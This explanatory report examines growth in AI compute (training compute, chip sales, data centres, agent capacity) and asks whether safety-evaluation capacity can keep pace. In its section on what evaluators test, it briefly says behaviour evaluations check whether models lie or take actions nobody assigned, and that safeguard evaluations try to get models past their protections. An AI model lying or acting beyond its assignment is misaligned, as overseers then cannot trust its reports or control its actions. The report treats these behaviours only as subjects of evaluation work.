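# How fast can AI compute and safety-evaluation capacity be scaled?

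## What is being scaled, and how is its growth measured?

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. Safety evaluation tests whether the resulting models could help someone make a weapon, whether they misbehave when left to work alone, and whether their protections hold when people attack them. Compute comes from chips and electricity, and outsiders can estimate how much of it exists from the revenues chipmakers report. Safety evaluation depends on a fairly small group of specialists, the tests they have written, and the access AI companies grant them, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of it exists. Comparing the growth of the two therefore requires choosing units first.

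### Chips, data centres and the two jobs they do

An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing huge numbers of simple sums in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. A single chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a countertop microwave. An AI data centre is a group of buildings filled with racks, the cabinets that hold these chips. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat from a cabinet two metres tall, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips.

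The chips are used for both training and inference. Training builds a model by running software that works through an enormous body of text and other data and adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections each time it makes a mistake. Inference is running the finished model to compute a response to a request. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky) gives figures of around 10^26 arithmetic operations for training a recent frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) and around 10^14 for one chatbot reply. A training run therefore takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, so it would reach that total after an average of a thousand replies per user.

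Building a model takes much more than the final training run. Developers also spend heavily on experiments, failed approaches and models they never release, and Epoch AI found that final runs made up a minority of research-and-development compute spending at all three companies for which it had figures. A safety evaluation mostly uses inference, because evaluators run the model many times and examine what it does.

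### Units of compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, notes that "compute" can mean a number of calculations or the hardware that performs them. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Dividing training compute by the hardware's speed gives the time training would take. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. A 2024 iPad Pro performs about 38 trillion operations a second, so it would need about 400,000 years to do the same training, if it had enough memory.

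Developers often keep training compute to themselves, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out two main methods. One multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed they reach in practice. Utilisation is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips wait for memory and for each other. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image model whose makers reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, the sum is

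$$2500 \times 86{,}400\ \text{s} \times 125\times10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 0.3 \approx 8.1\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The other method counts the operations directly. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data, where parameters are the adjustable connection strengths. (The 6 comes from two operations per connection when the model makes a prediction, and twice as many again when the software works backwards to correct it.)

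These estimates are rough. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence range of a factor of 3 either way for its best-documented models, 10 for less well-documented ones, and 31 for those whose estimates are speculative, including GPT-4. Errors this large make a comparison between two models unreliable, but they matter much less for a trend over several years in which the quantity has grown several thousandfold.

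Different chips can be added up in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* uses as the unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Counting chips alone can understate growth in computing power. By one estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of Google chips shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

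The H100-equivalent is still based on chips' rated specifications. A chip can do arithmetic quickly but move data slowly, and running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that, measured on the same chips, capacity for running agents grew 4.6× in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×.

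### New capacity and installed stock

New capacity is the computing power of the AI chips sold in a period. Installed stock is the computing power of all AI chips in existence at a given time. People often confuse the two, but they can grow at quite different rates. Suppose that chips sold in four successive years add 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units of computing power, starting from nothing. New capacity grows 6×, then 2.5×, then 2.5×. The stock at each year's end is 1, 7, 22 and 59.5, so it grows 7×, then 3.1×, then 2.7×. After sales growth slows, growth in the stock takes a while to fall to the same rate. If sales in the fifth year equalled those in the fourth, new capacity would not grow, but the stock would still rise by more than 60%.

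Both quantities are estimated rather than counted directly. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes splitting the company's reported revenue among its chip types and then dividing by estimated prices. This method gave 2.5 million Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025, about 15% below the equivalent of 3 million disclosed by Nvidia's chief executive, which is decent agreement for this kind of estimate. The totals also do not account for retirements, and they include chips that have been delivered but not yet switched on.

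World totals are also a poor guide to any one developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, and that Google reserves much of its computing power for customers and other internal uses. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used under half. Because their share can rise, compute at the frontier can grow faster than the world's stock.

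### What safety evaluators test

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as empirically assessing models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. Safety evaluations are those that concern serious harm, and there are four main kinds.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. In a common format for hacking skill, the model must break into a target computer and find a hidden string of text, the "flag". In biology, researchers may compare how far people get on a task with the model's help and with an internet search. Behaviour evaluations test what a model tends to do unprompted, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned to it. In safeguard evaluations, testers try to get past the protections around a model, for instance by persuading it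 to fulfil a harmful request. In the last kind, reviewers assess the whole company. They examine its safety procedures and check for weak inferences in the argument from its test results to a claim such as "this model cannot meaningfully help build a biological weapon".

More capable models need more safety testing because they cross more capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a two-stage process in which developers first test whether a model crosses a threshold for a dangerous capability. Only a model that crosses one needs protections against that danger, and those protections then have to be tested too.

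### Who does the testing, and when

Developers repeatedly test and fix their own models before release, and usually publish some of the results in a report called a system card. Third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, check those results or bring methods and expertise that the developer lacks. They include METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and companies' risk reports, and SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom estimates that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. In September 2026 Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced what NPR called the field's first embedded partnership, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

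Governments also test AI, and the bodies that matter most here are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026). Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network of such bodies, according to the network's guidance, NAAIMES (2026).

It is unclear whether any law requires developers to allow outside evaluation. NPR reported in September 2026 that none did. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the same month, lists the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and an Illinois statute, SB 315, among regulatory requirements in which third-party evaluations appear. However, a rule can mention outside evaluation without requiring it.

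A model may need evaluating several times, because its risks can still change after release. Most attention goes to the weeks before release, but UK AISI was already testing models both before and after deployment in 2024. That year, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed other moments that could call for a new evaluation: when a model in training outperforms the previous best, when a developer connects it to a new tool such as web search, or when outsiders find a better way to draw out its abilities.

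### Why evaluation capacity has no unit

Evaluation capacity is the amount of sound safety evaluation that evaluators can complete in a period, given their people, tests, compute, access and time. Compute can be measured by adding up FLOPs because one FLOP is much like another, but evaluations differ too much to be added up this way. An hour of a virologist's time cannot replace an hour of a hacker's, and a thousand automated questions may reveal less than an expert can find in an afternoon with the model.

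The number of completed assessments is a poor measure of evaluation capacity because it counts assessments equally even when they take very different amounts of work. In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, a standard tier of one to two weeks with some manual work, and a deep tier of several weeks with full teams of experts. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days, cut the scope to fit, and ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations that SecureBio helped to found through the AI Evaluator Forum, gives 20 business days as the minimum that an independent evaluation often needs. According to the Frontier Model Forum, results are also hard to compare because, without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently.

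It is also hard to tell whether an evaluation is sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. Doubling the number of tests does not double what evaluators learn if the tests share the same blind spot.

Researchers therefore use proxies, each with a different flaw. Staff numbers are easy to find, but they miss gains from better tools, and staff cannot test a model without access to it. Budgets can be compared from year to year, but they also rise when employers compete for the same few specialists, which adds no capacity. The number of completed assessments is the only proxy that measures output, but it has the problem just described. Expert hours probably come closest to measuring what is scarce, though they understate automated testing,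 which uses few of them.

Counting organisations is a worse measure than any of these. In a joint exercise by government institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the UK led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya running the models itself. A list of participants would count all three countries equally.

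### Growth factors and doubling times

Whatever the unit, the arithmetic of growth is the same. Let g be the annual growth factor, the number by which a quantity is multiplied in a year. After t years at a constant g, a quantity that started at Q₀ has reached Q₀ × gᵗ. It has doubled when gᵗ = 2, and solving for t and converting to months gives the doubling time:

$$T = \frac{12\,\ln 2}{\ln g}\ \text{months}.$$

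Some sources give growth in orders of magnitude per year, the number of tenfold increases, which is log₁₀ g. Two rates recur in the data on compute. For new capacity at 2.5× a year, the doubling time is T = 12 × 0.693 / 0.916 ≈ 9.1 months, and log₁₀ 2.5 ≈ 0.40. For training compute at 5× a year, T = 12 × 0.693 / 1.609 ≈ 5.2 months, and log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.70. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard shows each rate in all three forms, and its values match these after rounding. A common mistake is to read 2.5× a year as 250% growth, when it is 150%.

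The formula also applies to the ratio between two quantities. If one grows by a factor of g₁ a year and the other by g₂, their ratio grows by a factor of g₁/g₂ a year. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grew 5× a year and evaluation capacity doubled every year, which would be remarkably fast for any organisation that depends on experts. The ratio of compute to evaluation capacity would still grow 2.5× a year, doubling about every nine months. After three years it would be nearly 16 times as large.

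That ratio does not itself measure danger. Evaluators test models rather than FLOP, and a model trained with five times the compute is still one model. But it will probably cross more thresholds, work on longer tasks and need testing more often, so the demand for evaluation rises with compute, though nobody has measured well by how much. The practical question is whether the need for testing is growing faster than the capacity to do it.

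## How fast is AI compute growing?

Most public measurements of AI compute come from Epoch AI, and the growth rates in its data series range from 1.4× to 5× a year. The rates differ because one series covers a few very large training runs, while others cover every AI chip sold or a single site.

| Series | What it counts | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP that go into the largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
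| Run length | Time those models spend in training | since 2020 | 1.4× | about 2 years |
| New capacity | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Installed stock | 8-bit computing power of all AI chips sold to date | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 8.7 months |
| Capacity for agents | Agents' requests that the same chips could serve at once | mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6× | 5.5 months |
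| Largest data centre | Computing power of the record holder | since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Performance per dollar | Chip performance that an average dollar buys | since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

### Training compute

The rate of 5× a year covers only language models that ranked among the five largest by training compute when they were released. Their training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6× a year for the growth rate.

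Estimates for individual models allow a rough check. In Epoch AI's database, training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020 and training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 in July 2025. Compute therefore rose 1,600-fold in a little over five years, or 4.2× a year, which is near the bottom of the interval. But GPT-3 was unusually large for its time (Google's Meena, from four months earlier, took about a third as much compute), so starting from it understates the growth rate.

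Compute was growing at roughly this pace well before chatbots. A regression on 428 notable AI models released since 2010, including image classifiers and game players, gives growth of 4.7× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. The summary on the same page gives 4.4×. Release date accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute, because many notable models are small.

The trend is least certain for the most recent year. In mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, which was then about a year old. Another year of 5× growth would have raised the record to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Public data aren't enough to tell whether growth has slowed or a developer has trained a model that large without disclosing it.

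The errors in outside estimates may also change over time. If outsiders had the 2020 models right but now overestimate new ones by a factor of three, the true rise would be about 3,300-fold and the growth rate 4.1×. Overestimation is a real concern because Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the training compute of Claude, the company's model, have typically been too high.

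### More chips, better chips and longer runs

The growth factors for the number of chips, the speed each one reaches and the time they run multiply to give the 5×.

Run length is the easiest factor to isolate. Epoch AI found that it has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×), based on 38 frontier language models whose training times it could establish. Dividing the overall growth of 5× a year by 1.4 leaves about 3.6× a year for more chips and faster chips together.

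For the split between those two, the best figures describe AI supercomputers rather than training runs. Epoch AI compiled data on more than 500 such machines from 2019 to 2025 and found that the computing performance of the leading ones grew 2.5× a year. The number of chips in them grew 1.6× a year, according to the newsletter Superintelligence, in *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, which leaves about 1.6× for the speed of each chip. If chips in training runs improved at that rate too, the sum is roughly

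$$5 \approx 1.4\ (\text{time}) \times 1.6\ (\text{chip speed}) \times 2.2\ (\text{number of chips}).$$

On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about half of the growth, faster chips for somewhat under a third, and longer runs for a fifth. Epoch AI attributes about a third to longer runs, but it measures growth from 2018.

This split is rough, and the two datasets don't quite fit together. If supercomputer performance grows 2.5× a year and runs get 1.4× longer each year, compute would grow only 3.5× a year. Developers may have devoted a larger share of each machine to their biggest run, or spread runs over several machines. The mismatch may also come from differences between the samples.

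Most of the growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen about 3.5× a year, close to the 5× annual growth in training compute divided by the 1.49× annual improvement in performance per dollar. That improvement is an average, and progress has been uneven. In constant 2025 dollars, performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as most new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Price improvements over the next few years will depend a lot on when new generations of chips arrive.

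### Why longer runs stop paying

A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date has to choose when to start training. Starting earlier gives the run more time but means using older chips and algorithms, since a run mostly keeps the design it began with. Beyond a certain run length, starting even earlier makes the final model worse.

The calculation is short. Let L be the length of the run in years, and suppose that chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of e^r each year. A run that starts L years before the deadline misses the last L years of improvement, so its useful output is proportional to

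$$L\,e^{-rL}.$$

This is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms improve 3× and hardware price-performance improves 1.35×. Then r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Accounting for uncertainty in the inputs gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

An 8.6-month run reaches the maximum, but a 4.3-month run reaches 82% of it with half the chip time, so a developer that considers cost would probably stop well before 8.6 months. A 17-month run reaches only 74% of the maximum and uses twice the chip time of the 8.6-month run.

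On current trends, the length of training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The date depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that rate at about sixfold a year, twice what Epoch AI's calculation assumes. At the higher rate, the limit falls to 5.7 months, and average run lengths would have reached it early in 2026.

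Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from 5× to about 3.6× a year unless something else speeds up, and the doubling time rises from 5.2 months to 6.5. Over three years, compute would grow 46-fold instead of 125-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips for each run, either by building clusters faster or by distributing training across several sites.

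One objection is that developers can add newly bought chips partway through a training run. Epoch AI accepts that this is possible with engineering effort, so its main estimate leaves out growing budgets as a reason to wait. Better chips are still a reason to wait, because developers can't spend the same money on both today's chips and next year's.

### New capacity

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold across the industry each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. It grew roughly 6× in 2023, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

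An older Epoch AI figure of 3.3× a year since 2022 still circulates, for instance in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Despite the title, this figure also comes from a trend fitted to quarterly sales, so it measures growth in new capacity rather than installed stock. It is compatible with the 2.5× figure because the older trend includes the 2023 surge, and one year at 6× followed by two at 2.5× averages about 3.3× a year. The 2.5× figure better describes the current pace.

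Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips by the autumn of 2026, but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter. About 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

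Compute for the largest training runs grows 5× a year while chip supply grows 2.5×, partly because runs have lengthened and partly because the leading developers have taken a rising share of the chips. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around 4× a year after allowing for more efficient hardware. A developer whose computing power grows 4× a year and whose runs get 1.4× longer each year could increase the compute in its largest run 5.6× a year without giving that run a bigger share of its chips. Eventually, training compute can grow no faster than the world's stock of chips, because a company's share of world compute cannot exceed 100% and run length has the limit described above.

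### The largest data centre

The computing capacity of a single data centre limits how large a training run can be, unless the developer links several sites. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre had grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, based on a trend fitted to the ten record holders over that period. Colossus 1, built by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus held it in May 2026 with 760,000.

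The trend is based on only ten data points, each an estimate, usually derived from satellite images, permits and public statements about power. To see how much this uncertainty affected the trend, the analysts randomly altered the data 1,000 times in line with the estimates' likely errors and refitted the trend each time. The middle 90% of growth rates ran from 2.3× to 5.1× a year, which they call an illustrative range rather than a true confidence interval.

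The largest AI site is currently SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. In June, Epoch AI projected that it would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July, and by November Epoch's estimate was 1.5 million. Epoch also expected no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. After that, if construction keeps to schedule, a site in Cedar Rapids will reach 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion will reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The seven-month doubling time is therefore an average over long plateaus and sudden jumps.

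Colossus 2 is already far larger than the known training runs require. At 30% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the whole site could repeat Grok 4's training in about a week. In 8.6 months it could perform around 2 × 10^28 FLOP, forty times the compute used to train Grok 4. An operator is unlikely to give an entire site to one run for that long, and this site also serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Even so, a hardware shortage probably does not explain why the largest known run dates from July 2025.

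### Capacity for running agents

Running AI agents puts a different load on chips from training. An agent works in many short steps. Each step adds relatively few tokens (fragments of text, often words) to the agent's context, which is its running record of instructions, files and past actions. The context can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. The chip keeps a processed version of it in memory and rereads that version for each token it generates. Memory size therefore limits how many agents a chip can serve at once, and the speed of reading from memory limits how fast they run, leaving the arithmetic units idle much of the time.

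Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 could together handle 4.6 times as many simultaneous requests as all those sold by the second quarter of 2025. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the 90% range as 4.2× to 5.1×. The estimate uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which is based on a standard request with 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens.

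Newer chips explain most of the gap between this growth and the 2.6× growth in 8-bit compute. They have more and faster memory, better links to one another, and support for lower-precision numbers, which take up less memory. By the index, one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, a much bigger advantage than it has in 8-bit operations. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation supplied about 73% of global agent capacity but only half of global peak computing power.

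The index measures what hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, an openly downloadable Chinese model, a GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate would not change. But software for new chips is often less mature, and if the newest chips fall short by more than older ones, the 4.6× growth rate is too high.

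Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so growth in the stock should fall towards that rate. The step from the H200 to the GB300 was also exceptionally large, while the next step, to Nvidia's VR200, should multiply capacity per chip by about 2.2.

Safety evaluation mostly uses inference, so the agent series may matter more for it than training compute. Growth in that series means developers can run many more agents, all of which may need monitoring. It also means long agent tests become cheaper for evaluators who can get access to the chips.

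### How well compute tracks capability

Developers can now reach the frontier with less compute than the largest training runs use. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan believes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years came from algorithmic progress.

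Ho and colleagues put models that had taken different benchmarks on a single scale of ability, then estimated how much compute a given level of ability required over time. A sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency means that a developer can match this year's model next year with a sixth of the compute. A model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025 would take about 8 × 10^25 a year later, which is below Kaplan's 10^26.

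In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. More pretraining compute generally lowers the loss. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and it can add a great deal of capability without changing the pretraining loss. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article from the Chinese news site IT之家, reported Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137.

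Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 5.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4o. The extra compute raised the score by ten points, and reinforcement learning raised it by more than twice as much. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, so part of the apparent gain from better methods comes from moving compute from one stage of training to the other.

Capability growth has also changed pace without a matching change in the long-run compute trend. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI also reports that the price of using a model of fixed ability has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level of ability.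 Hardware improvement, at 1.49× a year, is far too slow to explain that fall on its own.

Kaplan still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and developers need it for the experiments that produce better algorithms. But training compute is a poor measure of how much a model can do. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, says the gap between training compute and capability could widen as AI takes over more of the algorithmic research. Outsiders have trouble checking how much of that research AI already does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the question with unusual access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

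Training compute is only weakly linked to capability, which matters for laws that use it to decide which models need oversight. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI. McCandlish now warns that this threshold alone could miss some capable models, and since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, then in about 15 months a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could fall below the lower threshold too.

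## How far ahead can a doubling time be projected?

Projecting a doubling time assumes that a quantity will keep growing at its recent rate. For AI compute, that assumption has worked fairly well over one or two years. Over three years or more, growth rates that all fit the data produce projections that differ severalfold, and some trends hit limits that the formula omits. The usual errors are easy to make even with good data, but a few lines of arithmetic will catch most of them.

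### Sales and stock

New capacity and installed stock grow at different rates even when nothing about the market changes. Suppose yearly sales start at 1 unit and grow by a constant factor g. After n years the stock is

$$S_n = 1 + g + \dots + g^{\,n-1} = \frac{g^n - 1}{g - 1},$$

and over the following year it grows by a factor of

$$\frac{S_{n+1}}{S_n} = g + \frac{g-1}{g^n - 1}.$$

If g is above 1, the second term is positive, so the stock grows faster than sales. The term shrinks over time, and the two rates converge. With g = 2.5, yearly sales are 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6, and the stock is 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4. The stock therefore grows 3.5×, then 2.8×, then 2.6×. Projecting the initial 3.5× growth for two more years would give a stock of 43, about 70% too high.

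The real figures follow this pattern. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to sales of 0.28 million H100-equivalents in 2022, 1.29 million in 2023 and 5.31 million in 2024. Ignoring older chips, the stock at the end of 2024 was about 6.9 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), sales in 2025 were 2.7× those of 2024, or about 14 million, which would take the stock to 21 million, 3.1× its size a year earlier. In the year to mid-2026 the stock grew 2.6×, almost the same as the 2.5× trend in sales.

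Epoch AI's older growth rate of 3.3× a year and its current rate of 2.5× are both for sales, but over different periods. The stock grew faster than both rates in 2024, at about 4.4×.

Part of that 4.4× comes from a gap in the data. The series for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024, so their sales appear to start from zero that year. Epoch AI says these makers accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024, but its own table gives them about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Without them, fourth-quarter sales grew 2.9× between 2023 and 2024 instead of 3.6×. The gap affects the long-term trend of 3.3× much less, probably by less than a tenth.

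If the industry sold 14 million H100-equivalents every year after 2025, the total stock would still grow 1.7× in 2026, 1.4× in 2027 and 1.3× in 2028. A slump in chip sales would therefore take years to have its full effect on the amount of compute available.

### Shares of a limited total

One quantity can outgrow another only until it has used all of it. If a training run takes a share s of the world's AI computing capacity, and the largest run's needs grow by a factor of g₁ a year while capacity grows by g₂, the run reaches a share c after

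$$t = \frac{\ln(c/s)}{\ln(g_1/g_2)}\ \text{years}.$$

In early 2025, the largest site, Colossus 1, had 200,000 H100-equivalents, about 2% of the 9.6 million that chipmakers had sold in total. If a run starts at that share, and runs grow 5× a year while capacity grows 2.5×, the share doubles every year. A single run would then need all the world's AI chips after ln 50 / ln 2 ≈ 5.6 years.

That calculation overstates the problem, because a factor of 1.4 in the yearly growth comes from longer runs. Only the remaining factor of 3.6 needs more computing power at any one moment, so the share grows 1.43× a year and reaches 100% after about 11 years.

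But on current trends, runs will reach their maximum useful length around May 2027. After that, developers who still wanted 5× growth a year would have to get all of it from more or better chips. The share would then double every year, and the time for it to reach 100% would fall back to just under six years.

The practical limit on one run's share of the world's chips is well below 100%, since no developer has all the chips or can use all of its own on one run. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* assumed that the best-resourced US company might hold a third of the country's AI power capacity and devote 80% of that to one run, or 26% of the total. If the same limit applied to the world's chips, a share starting at 2% would reach it in 3.7 years if runs stayed the same length, or 7.2 years if they could keep getting longer.

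### The leading developers' share

The same limit applies to whole companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million.

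These medians add up to 6.1 million. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. The five developers therefore had between 38% and 51% of the total.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 20% of the world's compute. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. If all five developers grew that fast, their combined share would reach 100% sooner, between the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2029.

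The evidence that developers' compute grows faster than the world's is weaker than the illustration suggests. OpenAI's compute rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Its share of all chips sold was around 6% in both 2023 and 2024 and nearly 9% in 2025, so almost all of the increase in share came in one year. Epoch AI itself says there isn't enough evidence for stable trend lines.

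Spending growth suggests that the shares are still rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, while capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing around 70% a year. But some of the developers' extra spending has gone on higher prices. By May 2026, the hourly price of using an AI chip had risen about 30% that year, and Epoch AI thinks these two companies are the most likely cause.

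A price rise like that is probably a sign that the leading developers are approaching the ceiling. They have to outbid other users for chips, so each further gain in share costs more. Once their share can't rise any further, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Their growth would then slow from about 4× a year to between 2.5× and 3×, which is still very fast.

### Which years to measure

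Sales of AI computing power grew about 6× in 2023 and have grown about 2.5× a year since. A projection made in early 2024 from the previous year's growth would have been about three times too high in under two years. Sales in the last quarter of 2023 were 0.53 million H100-equivalents, 5.9 times those of a year earlier. At that rate, they would have reached 11.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, but actual sales were 3.9 million.

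Small changes to the starting date can also change the estimated growth rate a lot when a series is short and moves in jumps. The record for the largest AI data centre was 80,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August 2024, 100,000 on 2 September 2024 and 300,000 on 23 June 2025. The record grew 3.9× a year measured from the September date, and starting 22 days earlier, in August, raises that to 4.6×. Fitting a line through all the points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

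A longer window averages out the jumps but includes years when the market was different. Epoch AI has also estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew 2.3× a year from 2019. That estimate covers one company's stock of chips, so it isn't strictly comparable with industry sales, but it would have been a much better guide to 2024 and 2025 than 2023 alone.

Reporting the doubling time for several time windows is safer than choosing which years to leave out. There is a good reason to leave 2023 out of a current trend, because the rush that followed ChatGPT can't happen again, but an analyst can find a reason to leave out almost any year. A large disagreement between the windows suggests that no single rate describes the data.

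### How uncertainty compounds

Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1× a year around its 3.3× trend. The two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year. After three years they give 20-fold and 69-fold growth, which differ by a factor of 3.5, and after five years the factor is 8.

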